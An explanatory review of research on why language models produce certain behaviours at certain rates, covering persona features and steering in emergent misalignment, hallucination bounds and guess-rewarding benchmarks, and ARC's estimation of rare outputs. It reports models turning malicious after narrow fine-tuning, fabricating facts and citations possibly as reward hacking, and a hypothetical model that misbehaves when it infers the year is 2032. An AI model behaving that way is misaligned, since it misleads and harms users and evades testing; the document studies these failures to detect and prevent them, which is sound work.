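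activations ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

In a sparse autoencoder, nearly all the feature strengths f are zero. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) trained one for OpenAI's GPT-4o in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. It has 2.1 million directions and uses 64 of them at each token. The researchers read the passages that activate a feature most to find out what it corresponds to.

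A label based on such passages is only a guess. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, following Harding, set three conditions for saying that activations represent a property such as sarcasm. The activations must carry information about the property. The network must use that information, so that removing it changes the output. Inserting the activation pattern where it doesn't belong must also cause predictable errors.

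Researchers test the second and third conditions by steering. While the model writes, a program adds a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations at every token:

new activations = activations + α × d

A positive α strengthens the feature and a negative one weakens it. The researchers generate many answers at each value of α and count how many belong to the class.

Suppose steering raises the score of "No" by 1 relative to "Sure" at the start of an answer and changes nothing else. This multiplies the odds of "No" by 2.72. On a prompt where "No" had a probability of 0.30, its probability rises to 0.54 and the refusal rate rises from 34% to 53%. On a prompt where "No" had a probability of 0.001, its probability rises only to 0.0027. A feature can therefore have a large effect on one prompt and almost none on another.

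Strong steering also garbles the text, so Wang and colleagues looked for the greatest steering strength that left at most 10% of answers incoherent. OpenAI's summary, *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), compares steering to a "blunt instrument".

### Harmful answers after narrow training

Researchers have used these methods most on emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues described in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained the finished model a little further) on 6,000 programming requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Wang and colleagues got the same effect from wrong advice about health, law, cars and other subjects. When a user asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on wrong car maintenance advice listed robbing a bank first.

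But most answers stay harmless. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four open-weight models on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice and asked each one eight open questions, 30 times each. Between 17% and 35% of the answers were both coherent and misaligned, compared with at most one answer in 240 after training on good advice. An explanation has to account for this rise in probability from almost nothing to about a quarter.

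### OpenAI's persona features

Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o before and after harmful fine-tuning:

1. They gave both versions 44 questions, ranked all 2.1 million features by how much their average activity had risen, and kept the top 1,000.
2. They added each of these to the original GPT-4o at a fixed strength and kept the 40 that led to the most misaligned answers.
3. They adjusted the strength for each of the 40 and kept the ten most effective.
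4. They subtracted each of the ten from the misaligned models to see whether the rate fell.

The most effective feature, which Wang and colleagues call the toxic persona, is most active on quotations from morally dubious characters, such as war criminals and fictional villains. Adding it made the original GPT-4o answer like a comically evil character. Subtracting it almost completely removed the misalignment that came from insecure code, but not the misalignment from bad legal advice. Several of the other nine features relate to sarcasm.

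The researchers propose that a model learns many characters from its training text, and that some of these are more likely than others to give bad advice. Training on bad advice strengthens those characters, which then behave badly on other subjects too. One test supports the first part of this explanation. When the researchers added the toxic persona feature to the original model, without any fine-tuning, the wrong answers in every bad-advice dataset became more probable, and most of the correct answers became less probable.

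The feature was already more active when 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, although the measured misalignment rate was still 0%. The rate rose only once bad examples made up 25% of the health data or 75% of the code. A model with a small probability of misalignment can still score 0% on 44 questions, so the feature's increased activity may have reflected a change too small for the sampling to detect.

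One class of behaviour can have more than one internal cause. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on ordinary human-written text, some of it harmless, also made it give answers that the judge labelled misaligned. But these models were often incoherent as well, and the toxic persona feature was hardly active in them. Someone who knew only the misalignment rate could easily have attributed both kinds of model's misaligned answers to the same persona.

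### Features that protect, and features behind particular answers

Fine-tuning weakens some features as well. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment*, from December 2025, reports that the feature whose activity fell most is most active on the marker that opens an assistant's reply and on explanatory web pages. Adding it back brought misalignment below 1% in every misaligned model without making the answers incoherent. Many of the other weakened features could also restore good behaviour, but subtracting them from the original GPT-4o did little harm. So the rate of misalignment seems to depend both on features that promote it and on others that suppress it.

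Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, compared answers instead of models. They took a model trained on wrong health information and collected 35 pairs of answers, each with one harmful and one harmless answer to the same prompt. For every feature, they estimated how much less probable an answer would have been if the feature's activity on the prompt had been merely average. The estimate multiplies two things:

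(how strongly the feature favours the answer) × (how far its activity is above average)

A feature scores highly only if it is active and can promote the answer. The researchers then subtracted each feature's score for the harmless answer from its score for the harmful one.

Both answers follow the same prompt, so the second factor is the same for both, and the method can't explain why the two runs differed. It finds features that make harmful answers to that prompt more likely in every run, which is what a class-level explanation needs.

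The top feature was new and most active on heated political writing. Adding it to a model with no misaligned behaviour raised the misalignment rate by 53 percentage points, more than any other feature tested. It was also the most effective at producing a different fault, in which the model endorses users' beliefs when it shouldn't.

### Anthropic's persona vectors

Chen and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) did without a sparse autoencoder. As *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) describes their method, they ran a model with instructions to be evil, ran it again with instructions to be kind, and subtracted one set of average activations from the other:

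persona vector = average activations when evil − average activations when kind

Chen and colleagues found that narrow fine-tuning moves a model's activations along such vectors. According to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), the vectors predict how a fine-tuned model's behaviour will shift, and steering with them changes the behaviour in both directions. As a remedy, Chen and colleagues propose adding the unwanted vector during training and removing it afterwards, so that training is less likely to build the same shift into the network.

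OpenAI's team searched a huge dictionary for whatever had changed, whereas Anthropic's team chose a trait first and constructed a direction for it. Reassuringly, both found directions that control the behaviour. Soligo and colleagues (2025), whose work Wang and colleagues summarise, found a direction by contrasting misaligned answers with aligned ones. Removing it made many different misaligned models more aligned.

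These accounts explain why the rate rises, but not why it reaches 20% rather than 50%. Shifting the scores toward a harmful answer makes one more likely but not certain, which would fit a rate that falls between 0% and 100% and varies from question to question. Railton would want the researchers to derive the rate from the mechanism, but they only measured it.

### Replications and rival accounts

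Vetter and colleagues repeated OpenAI's analysis on their four open models. They picked 25 to 39 features per model whose descriptions suggested a link to misalignment or safety, and added each one to a model trained on good advice:

| Model | Features tried | Features that caused misalignment | Highest rate from steering | Rates after harmful fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 29 | 9 | 62% | 25–35% |
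| Gemma 2 9B | 39 | 7 | 35% | 17–28% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33 | 4 | 25% | 23–27% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 25 | 5 | 16% | 21–27% |

In Gemma 3, the strongest feature is active on attempts to talk an assistant into an "uncensored" or "evil" mode, much like OpenAI's toxic persona feature. Vetter and colleagues also steered three of the models with 50 random features each, drawn from the same pool of features that fine-tuning had changed most. Even at their most effective steering strengths, the random features produced misaligned answers in 0.06% to 0.20% of cases on average, against 2.2% to 4.6% for the chosen features. So disturbing the network does not cause this effect in general. Still, four in five of the chosen features did not cause misalignment, and how much fine-tuning had changed a feature did not predict how well it steered.

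Steering also reduced misalignment in models trained on bad medical advice. Strengthening one safety-related feature cut the misalignment rate from 23% to 1.7% in Llama, from 21% to 2.5% in Qwen and from 27.5% to 1.3% in Gemma 2.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026), by contrast, finds only limited evidence of a stable internal sign of misalignment. In its experiments, misaligned models seemed to recover almost at once when trained on a few good examples, but much of this effect depended on the length of the answers in the training data. When the lengths were equalised, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and recovery. Wang and colleagues had re-aligned GPT-4o with just 120 examples of secure code, and it would be worth checking whether answer length contributed to that result too.

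Other researchers accept the behaviour but dispute the role of personas. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* cites an account by Wyse and colleagues in which the fine-tuned model follows instructions more closely and perceives hostile intent. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) suggests that fine-tuning may damage the network's ability to keep characters apart, instead of just strengthening a bad one. It proposes testing this by fine-tuning a model on harmful data while also training it to keep its old questionnaire answers for each character it plays. If the assistant still turned harmful while the other characters stayed distinct, the collapse would not be necessary for the harmful behaviour.

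### Planning a rhyme

A feature can also determine one property of an output without determining the rest. For example, in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a rhyming couplet. The first line ended with "grab it", and the model's second line ended with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model began the second line.

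When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature at that point, the model wrote a line that ended with "habit" instead. When they inserted a feature for "green", the line ended with "green", although that doesn't rhyme. In both cases, the earlier words in the line also changed to lead up to the new ending.

Here the class is all second lines that end with "rabbit". The features at the line break help explain why such lines are common, but they don't determine which of the many possible lines the model writes. The evidence is more direct than a typical steering result because the researchers removed a feature that was active when the model wrote normally.

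### What steering leaves uncertain

Adding a feature until misalignment appears shows that the feature can raise the rate of misalignment, but not that it did so in an unsteered model. In Vetter and colleagues' study, the features that were best at causing misalignment in Qwen and Gemma 2 did not consistently remove it from the fine-tuned versions of the same models, so something else was probably responsible for it there.

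Subtracting a feature is a better test, but it can push the feature far below its usual level, which may suppress behaviour that the feature did not cause. A stricter test would return the feature to its level before fine-tuning. If that cut the misalignment rate from 30% to 12%, the feature's rise would have been necessary for 18 of the 30 percentage points. Researchers could also raise the feature in the original model to its level after fine-tuning. If the rate there rose only to 9%, the other changes from fine-tuning would matter too.

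Such figures would not be shares of a whole. In the Gemma 2 model trained on bad medical advice, 27.5% of answers were misaligned. Subtracting a feature for megalomaniac declarations reduced this to about 1%, and so did adding a feature for polite uncertainty. If each drop measured the share of misalignment due to that feature, the two shares would total nearly 200%. Both features may act on the same later step in the network, or a harmful answer may require the first feature to be present and the second to be absent. Steering the features one at a time can't distinguish these possibilities.

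Vetter and colleagues also tried to make features more active through training. For each of 23 features that could cause misalignment, they fine-tuned a model on the 1,000 web pages that activated that feature most. The feature became more active in 21 cases, but training on human-written pages did not reliably make the models misaligned. This result is harder to interpret because the models often began to write like web pages instead of answering. When another model turned such pages into questions and answers, training on these made up to 10% of Gemma 3's answers misaligned, compared with 4% for questions and answers based on random pages under the same training settings. The subject matter and the form of the training data therefore both contribute, and an explanation based on one persona feature leaves out the form.

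Ayonrinde and Jaburi set a more demanding standard, which requires an explanation to match the network's intermediate steps as well as its outputs. In *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), they cite two research teams that studied how the same network solves an algorithmic task. Each team found an explanation that looked valid, but the two mechanisms contradict each other. A successful steering experiment gives little evidence about intermediate steps, because it changes the activations at one layer and measures how often the behaviour appears in the output.

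### Findings that change with the data

To find the steps in between, researchers look for a circuit, a small set of network connections that carries out a task. One common task is to choose a singular verb after "The book on the table" and a plural one after "The books on the table". To score a connection, they give the network the first phrase but replace the value passing through that connection with the one from the second phrase. The more this changes the probability of a singular verb, the higher the score. They average the scores over many pairs of phrases and keep the highest-scoring connections.

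*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) treats an interpretability result as an estimate from a sample. When computed exactly, the effect of a typical connection in GPT-2 small had a standard deviation across prompts of about half its mean. With the faster approximations that researchers normally use, the standard deviation was often larger than the mean.

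Méloux and colleagues tested how much the choice of prompts matters by redrawing each set at random 100 times and searching for the circuit again. They measured the agreement between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The average was 0.56, so two circuits of 20 connections would share about 14. Changing the search method could have a much larger effect. In one model, two reasonable versions of the search produced circuits whose agreement with a typical circuit was below 0.1. The researchers tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if the average agreement is above 0.8.

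Better methods can reduce part of this variation. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) developed a method whose circuits vary no more than the leading method's when the prompts are redrawn, and often vary less. They also found that a model can use different circuits for differently worded prompts for the same task. For the verb task in GPT-2 small, the wordings fell into two groups whose circuits had almost nothing in common.

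Méloux and colleagues had found much better agreement, about 0.80, after rewording prompts. The two results may be compatible, because Méloux and colleagues did not reword the verb task, and they compared circuits averaged over many prompts, which may have hidden such groups. Wu and colleagues compared circuits for individual prompts.

Persona features have so far been more consistent than this. Wang and colleagues found much the same features in models fine-tuned on different kinds of bad advice. Vetter and colleagues found four features that caused misalignment in Llama, three of which Arditi and Chen had already found using a different selection method. But Wang and colleagues measured misalignment on only 44 questions, and Vetter and colleagues on only eight. If a network handles differently worded questions in different ways, a feature that controls the misalignment rate on these questions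 may have much less effect on others.

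## Why training produces certain errors at certain rates

A persona feature can make misaligned answers more common, but the feature itself comes from training. For some errors, researchers can estimate the rate from the training data and the training objective without looking inside the network. The best-studied case is fabrication, usually called hallucination, in which a model states something plausible but false. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday three times and told it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn.

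Developers train a language model in two stages. In pretraining, the network learns to predict text from a huge collection, which produces a base model. Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues derive a minimum error rate for base models and give a less formal explanation of why post-training doesn't remove the errors.

### Writing true statements and recognising them

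The derivation compares writing true statements with sorting statements into true and false. Any base model can do the sorting, because it gives every statement a probability. Let V be the set of plausible true statements and E the set of plausible false ones. Half of the test statements are drawn from V, in proportion to how often they occur in ordinary text, and half are drawn from E, each with equal probability. The sorting rule labels a statement true if the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of statements in E.

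If this rule mislabels a share m of the test, the probability that the model writes a false statement is

error rate ≥ 2m − |V|/|E| − δ

where δ measures how badly calibrated the model is. The proof treats the two kinds of mistake separately:

1. *False statements labelled valid.* Each one has a probability of 1/(2|E|) of appearing in the test. The model writes it with a probability above 1/|E|, which is more than twice as high.
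2. *True statements labelled invalid.* Suppose these make up 20% of ordinary text, and so 10% of the test. If δ is zero, 20% of the model's own output also consists of statements below the threshold. Only a little of that output can be true, because there are at most |V| true statements below the threshold and each has a probability of at most 1/|E|. The rest is false.

The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors. Real data do, which would normally make the error rate higher.

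δ is the difference between two shares, the share of the model's output and the share of ordinary text made up of statements to which the model gives a probability above 1/|E|. Pretraining pushes this difference towards zero because it minimises the average of −log(probability) over the training texts. If the two shares differed, scaling all the probabilities above the threshold up or down together would reduce that average.

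### Birthdays that appear once

The formula doesn't give a number until someone works out m. For facts that follow no pattern, counting is enough. Kalai and colleagues assume that each question has one correct answer, picked at random, so that knowing other people's birthdays doesn't help with a new one. Let N be the number of training examples, and s the number of questions answered exactly once in them, divided by N. With a probability of at least 99%, any training method then produces a model with

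error rate ≥ s − 2/|E| − (35 + 6 ln N)/√N − δ

Here |E| is the number of wrong answers to each question, which is 364 for birthdays.

Suppose the data contain 100 million examples about birthdays, and 20 million of them are each the only mention of a person's birthday. Then s is 0.2, the second term is about 0.005 and the third about 0.015, so the error rate is at least 0.18 − δ. Kalai and colleagues also prove that some perfectly calibrated model has an error rate of at most s − s/365 + 13/√N, or about 0.201. The most accurate calibrated model therefore gets between 18% and 20% of birthday questions wrong.

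The 20% is a share of examples, not people. If the other 80 million examples cover 4 million people with twenty mentions each, 83% of the people appear only once, but s is still 0.2. The theorem also assumes that users ask about people as often as the training texts mention them. If users asked about obscure people more often, the error rate would be higher.

The use of facts seen once goes back to an estimate by Alan Turing, which I. J. Good published in 1953. If we remove one example at random from the data, the chance that no other example gives that person's birthday is exactly s, the share of examples whose birthday appears only once. A new question resembles the removed example, so if s is 20%, there is about a 20% chance that the question concerns someone whose birthday the model has never seen. Questions about these unseen people cause the errors. A model with enough memory could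 learn the birthdays that appear once.

When a calibrated model gives a birthday for someone whose birthday was not in its training data, each day of the year has a probability of about 0.3%, so the answer has about a 99.7% chance of being wrong. We can therefore explain why the model gives a wrong date without being able to predict which one.

Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version of this result in "Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate" (2024). That version did not include questions or the option of answering "I don't know".

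### What the bound leaves open

A model could avoid fabrication by learning every birthday in its training data and answering "I don't know" about everyone else. If every training example gives a date, such a model has a δ of 0.2, and the bound falls below zero. Adding examples of "I don't know" to the data wouldn't be enough to prevent fabrication, because a calibrated model abstains only as often as the training texts do. Kalai and colleagues conclude that fabrication is inevitable for well-calibrated base models but not for finished assistants.

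Das and Srivastava (2026), in *Innovation*, ask whether a model could avoid fabrication by being miscalibrated in some other way. Using the 2024 framework, they prove that a model that produces statements outside its training data will very probably produce false ones, however well calibrated it is. More data doesn't help as long as the model keeps producing new statements. The proof assumes that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true, which is reasonable for birthdays but not for arithmetic, where a model can learn a rule and get new sums right.

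The bound doesn't identify which birthdays a model will get wrong or what dates it will give instead. A model that always guessed 1 January and one that spread its guesses over the year could have the same error rate. The bound is also only a minimum. If a model got 50% of birthdays wrong, the theorem would explain why the rate isn't close to zero, but not why it is 50%. The theorem has the advantage of applying to any network and any training method. Like Fisher's account of the sex ratio, it doesn't need to describe how the result came about.

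It also fails to explain some common fabrications. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), an updated version of the work, contrasts country capitals with references to books and articles. Training texts mention both repeatedly, so s should be low for both. Models rarely get capitals wrong, but they often make up references. The researchers suggest that a neural network may simply store titles less well than a database does.

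The first formula allows for this, because m can be high when a network is unsuited to a task. Kalai and colleagues give the example of an old kind of model that predicts each word from only the previous two, so it can't distinguish "She lost it and was completely out of" from "He lost it and was completely out of". If the two prompts are equally common and the only endings are "her mind" and "his mind", the model completes at least half of the prompts incorrectly, however much data it has.

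Guo and Li (2026) show in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality* that if a model can't store every fact, the best use of its memory is to be highly confident in some false statements as well as in the true ones. In their idealised setting, this happens even with perfect data and training. This result might explain made-up references better than the birthday theorem, which puts no limit on memory.

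### Testing the link with facts seen once

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the 2024 theorem by changing how often facts appeared in the training data. They first used very simple models that wrote facts about films, choosing each item, such as the director, based only on the previous item. As the share of facts seen once rose from 0% to 100%, fabrication rose from about 0% to about 50%. A perfectly calibrated model would have come close to 100%, but these models became less calibrated as the share rose.

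The researchers then fine-tuned small language models on 10,000 invented biographies and deliberately made them overconfident by repeating some examples. In T5-Small, repeating 5% of the examples ten times near the end of training cut fabrication by about 40%. In two versions of GPT-2, late repetition increased fabrication, while early repetition reduced it by 8% to 10%. The theorem is compatible with both results because worse calibration lowers the minimum error rate, but the actual rate can still rise if the model becomes too confident in false statements.

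Facts seen only once in training also seem to make new statements that are true more common. In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) trained two open models to propose chemical formulas for materials with given properties. They counted a formula as a discovery if it exactly matched that of a material added to a public database after the training data was collected. They also varied the share of training examples whose combination of elements appeared in no other example. The models made more discoveries when this share was higher.

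One of the models produced more correct new formulas and more false ones as the share rose, when tested on other materials from the same version of the database as the training data. Some of the "false" formulas may have met the request, because only the recorded formula counted as correct. Uzunoglu and colleagues express this trade-off as q/(1 − q) discoveries per fabrication, where q is the probability that a model's plausible new guess is true. For birthdays, q is 1/365, so a model makes one correct guess for every 364 errors. In chemistry, some unseen formulas are much more plausible than others, so q can be far higher.

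Calibration also mattered. After training on the same examples three or five times, a model's calibration worsened as the share of examples seen once rose, and discoveries no longer increased.

### Grading that rewards guesses

Post-training could teach a model to abstain, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual tests discourage this. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". A guess with a 10% chance of being right therefore scores 0.1 points more on average than abstaining. Nine of the ten popular tests they examined used this scoring. Developers use test scores to choose between versions of a model, so they tend to choose the versions that guess.

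On SimpleQA, a test of factual questions, OpenAI's o4-mini answered almost every question and got more than three-quarters of them wrong. GPT-5-mini often abstained and gave far fewer wrong answers, but also slightly fewer correct ones.

As a remedy, the researchers propose penalising wrong answers and stating the penalty in the question. If a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, a guess that is right with probability p earns on average

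p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

The average score from guessing is positive only if p, the chance of being right, is greater than t. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A guess with an 80% chance of being right then gains 0.2 points on average, and one with a 60% chance loses 0.6.

In the 2026 version, Kalai and colleagues tested how such penalties affect the case for a simple safeguard. A model answers each question twice and abstains if the two answers disagree. The average scores on SimpleQA's 4,326 questions were:

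| Model | Usual accuracy | With safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | With safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

A developer who looked only at accuracy would reject the safeguard, and one who used the penalised score would adopt it. This difference supports the claim about incentives, but it doesn't show that accuracy scores caused these models to fabricate.

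Stating a penalty may not be enough to change a model's behaviour. At penalties of 3 and 9 points, all four models scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better never answering. They abstained more as the penalty rose, but not enough. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) cites another test, RiskEval, in which abstention hardly changed with the stated penalty. It also cites a study in which telling models to abstain had more effect than the size of the penalty.

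Changing the reward during training is a more direct test. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) reports that moderate rewards for "I don't know" significantly reduced wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. So the reward can change the error rate, but this doesn't show that ordinary post-training had raised it.

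*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, 2026) compared twelve versions of open models from different stages of training on 900 questions. Base models fabricated citations in 4.8% of cases and post-trained models in 56.7%. Asking for citations sharply increased fabrication in the post-trained models but not in the original base models.

We would expect this if post-training rewarded answers that merely look well sourced. But post-trained models also follow instructions better, and a base model that gives no citations when asked cannot fabricate any. Naboulsi had also predicted that fabrication would rise most on the questions where it was most tempting, but it did not. Naboulsi answers the question in the title with "possibly, but not proven", because the study did not change the reward during training.

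### Why likely answers are easier to get right

Pretraining can also cause errors even when the model has all the information it needs. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy and colleagues (2023) reasoned that a network trained to predict text should do better when the correct answer is likely text, even in tasks where that likelihood is irrelevant. They tested this on several tasks, including simple ciphers. A shift cipher moves every letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet, so with a shift of 13, "cat" becomes "png". A short program can decode any message encoded this way perfectly, whether or not the message makes sense.

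GPT-4 decoded 51% of messages correctly when the answer was a likely sentence, and only 13% when it was an unlikely sequence of words, according to *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models* (2025). Bayes' rule suggests why:

P(answer given message) is proportional to P(message given answer) × P(answer)

Suppose a model's imperfect decoding favours the correct word over a similar one by 20 to 1. If the wrong word is 50 times as common in that position, the odds become 20 to 50, and the model picks the correct word 29% of the time. If the correct word is 50 times as common, the odds are 1,000 to 1 in its favour. This explains why accuracy is higher for likely sentences, but we would need to know how well GPT-4 decodes letters to derive its accuracy of 51% on likely sentences and 13% on unlikely ones.

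Reasoning step by step doesn't remove the effect. *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) found that GPT-4's accuracy on shift ciphers still depended on how likely the answer was, and generally fell as the shift grew. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024) tested o1, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, on the same task. o1's accuracy ranged from 47% for the least likely answers to 92% for the most likely, and it tended to use more tokens on unlikely ones. Current models are much more capable, so their accuracy may be far higher. A model that decoded every message correctly would show no gap in accuracy, but it might still use more tokens on unlikely messages.

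These percentages are shares of many different messages, so unlike the refusal rate for a single prompt, they don't require random draws. At temperature zero, a model might always decode one message correctly and always fail on another, and the likelihood of the answers could still help explain how many it gets right. Similarly, a model that gives the same made-up date whenever it is asked about a particular person will be wrong about roughly 364 in every 365 people whose birthdays it has never seen. A temperature of zero changes the probabilities with which the model produces its answers, and δ depends on those probabilities, so the exact bound would need a new δ. For instance, if "I don't know" became the top choice for every unseen person, these errors would disappear.

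## Calculating a probability from the network's structure

Counting outputs is a good way to estimate a refusal rate of 34%, but not the rate of a behaviour that never appears in the test. Suppose a tester runs a prompt n times and gets no harmful reply. If the probability of a harmful reply is p, the chance of that result is (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n. The tester can therefore conclude, with 95% confidence, only that p is below about 3/n, a bound known as the rule of three. A thousand harmless replies are compatible with a harm rate of up to about 0.3%, or about 3,000 harmful replies a day if a million people send the prompt each day.

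Ruling out a one-in-a-billion rate this way would take three billion runs. Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, point out that if p is far below 1/n, the frequency measured over n runs is almost always zero, so it can't distinguish 10⁻¹⁰ from 10⁻²⁰. A tester could do as well by guessing zero without running anything. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* notes that this guess already has a tiny error, which any serious method has to beat. If p is one in a million, guessing zero has a squared error of 10⁻¹². Sampling with 1,000 runs has an average squared error of 10⁻⁹, because about one batch in a thousand contains a harmful reply and gives an estimate of 0.1%.

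The alternative is to derive the probability from the network, as Railton wanted for a decaying nucleus.

### Deriving a rare probability from its parts

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a research organisation that works on preventing catastrophic behaviour by AI systems, hopes to do this. Alignment Research Center's *Competing with sampling* (2025) gives a simple example. A program checks a model's outputs and labels one catastrophic only if three conditions all hold, each of which has a probability of one in a million. If the structure of the model shows that the conditions are independent, the probability of a catastrophe is

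10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ = 10⁻¹⁸

Finding a catastrophe by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Measuring the conditions separately takes about three million, one million for each. (That gives only a rough figure, since a million runs have a 37% chance of missing a one-in-a-million event altogether. With 100 million runs per condition, the standard error of the product would be about 17%.)

The result depends heavily on the three conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the probability would be 10⁻⁶, a trillion times higher, and measuring each condition separately would not reveal the difference.

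*Low probability estimation* (Hilton, 2025), a talk about ARC's work, gives a more realistic example. A model behaves well unless the documents it reads indicate that the year is 2032. Testers could write fake newspaper articles from 2032, but a capable model might spot inconsistencies in them. Someone who examined the network might instead find three neurons that each check a different detail, and see that the model misbehaves if all three are active. They could then estimate the probability of misbehaviour without writing a convincing article.

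In these examples, chance enters through the input, and the model itself is deterministic. Text generation with random draws fits the same scheme. When a listener asked about this, Hilton replied that one can treat the draws as random bits supplied alongside the input. For a fixed prompt,

P(class) = the share of all possible strings of random bits that lead to an output in the class

The 215 million harmful seeds out of 4.3 billion in the earlier example are a share of this kind. Random bits can also produce the prompts. ARC suggests passing random noise through a generative model that turns it into realistic inputs, then treating the two models as one.

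So a method that works for deterministic networks with random inputs could, in principle, derive a harm rate of 5%. But a reply of several hundred tokens requires several hundred passes through the network, with a random draw after each. Hilton accepts that a method able to handle this sounds "scarily ambitious".

### First attempts on small language models

Wu and Hilton avoided the problem in 2024 by studying a single token at temperature zero. They gave random sequences of tokens, such as English words or pieces of computer code, to three small language models with one, two and four layers. They picked target tokens that a model ranked first for between one input in 100,000 and one in a billion. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model 4.3 billion times on each kind of input. The methods they were testing could use only about 65,000 runs.

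One type of method, importance sampling, draws inputs from a distribution altered to make the target token more likely, then corrects for the change. If the alteration makes an input 1,000 times as common, each occurrence of that input is weighted by 1/1,000.

The other type works with the network's activations. The best version takes the list of activations just before the final scores in each run and splits it into two parts. It then combines every first part with every second part, so 65,000 runs give about 4.3 billion artificial lists. As with the three conditions, this assumes the parts are independent.

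Importance sampling was usually the more accurate of the two types, and both beat ordinary sampling. But importance sampling has to find inputs that trigger the behaviour, which may be impossible for something like the 2032 model. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) reports that even in the small models, the search often finds nothing for the rarest tokens and returns an estimate of zero. It also reports that the splitting method tends to overestimate. The method makes the two parts uncorrelated, which doesn't guarantee that they are independent.

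Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches the rare event in stages. For example, it could estimate a probability of one in a billion using nine stages, each passed by one in ten sets of activations. With similar penalties for overestimates and underestimates, it beat the splitting method on two of the three models and nearly tied on the third. With much heavier penalties for underestimates, the splitting method could do better, because it tends to overestimate. A developer who mainly fears missing a danger might therefore prefer the splitting method, even though it is more biased.

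### What "mechanistic" means

ARC has since moved to simpler networks and a stricter aim. It wants mechanistic estimates, meaning ones that follow from the network's structure. ARC has no formal definition of "mechanistic", but its *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research* (2026) gives the working rule of never assuming that unseen behaviour resembles what has been observed.

ARC illustrates this with a program that has checked a hundred inputs. Suppose a network takes 20 bits as input, which gives 1,048,576 possible inputs, and the initial estimate of its average output, based on a rough argument, is 0. The program runs the network on a hundred inputs and gets 1 every time. A sampling estimate of the average would be 1. The mechanistic estimate is 100/1,048,576, or about 0.0001, because it counts the hundred known outputs and keeps the initial estimate of 0 for all the other inputs.

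A hundred randomly chosen inputs are very good evidence about the rest, and ARC doesn't deny this. It argues that the sample shows only that there is some reason for the high average, not what the reason is. If the network always outputs 1, ARC expects there to be a short explanation, and the mechanistic estimate should rise to 1 once the program receives it.

Where there is no such reason, the cautious estimate can be better. *A Mike's-Eye View* gives the example of whole numbers up to 2³⁰, about a billion, scored +1 if they have an even number of prime factors and −1 if they have an odd number. Suppose someone checks 1,000 of them and finds 520 even and 480 odd. The sampling estimate of the average score is 40/1,000, or 0.04. The mechanistic estimate treats the unchecked numbers as equally likely to be +1 or −1, so it is 40/2³⁰, or almost zero, which is much closer to the true average.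 Under the rule, the person may choose the 1,000 numbers at random but may not treat them as representative.

### The matching sampling principle

ARC conjectures that mechanistic estimates can always do at least as well as sampling, given a suitable explanation of the network. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

To state it, let θ be the network's weights, c a context and x a random input. For a chatbot, c could be the prompt and x the random draws, with M(c, x) equal to 1 if the reply belongs to the class and 0 otherwise. The average of M over x is then the class probability for prompt c. The principle holds that every network design has an estimator G, and every set of weights has an explanation π of roughly the same length as θ or shorter, such that for any tolerance ε:

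1. G takes no longer than a fixed multiple of the time needed for 1/ε² runs of the network.
2. Averaged over contexts, its squared error is no larger than that of 1/ε² samples:

average over c of (G(θ, π, c, ε) − average of M over x)² ≤ ε² × average over c of the variance of M over x

3. G is mechanistic.

For example, an ε of 0.1 allows as much time as about 100 runs take. If every prompt had a refusal rate of 34%, the typical error could be at most 4.7 percentage points, which is the typical error from counting refusals in 100 runs.

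Without the contexts, the explanation could just be the answer. A single explanation no longer than the network can't list the answers for every possible prompt, so it has to describe something those answers have in common.

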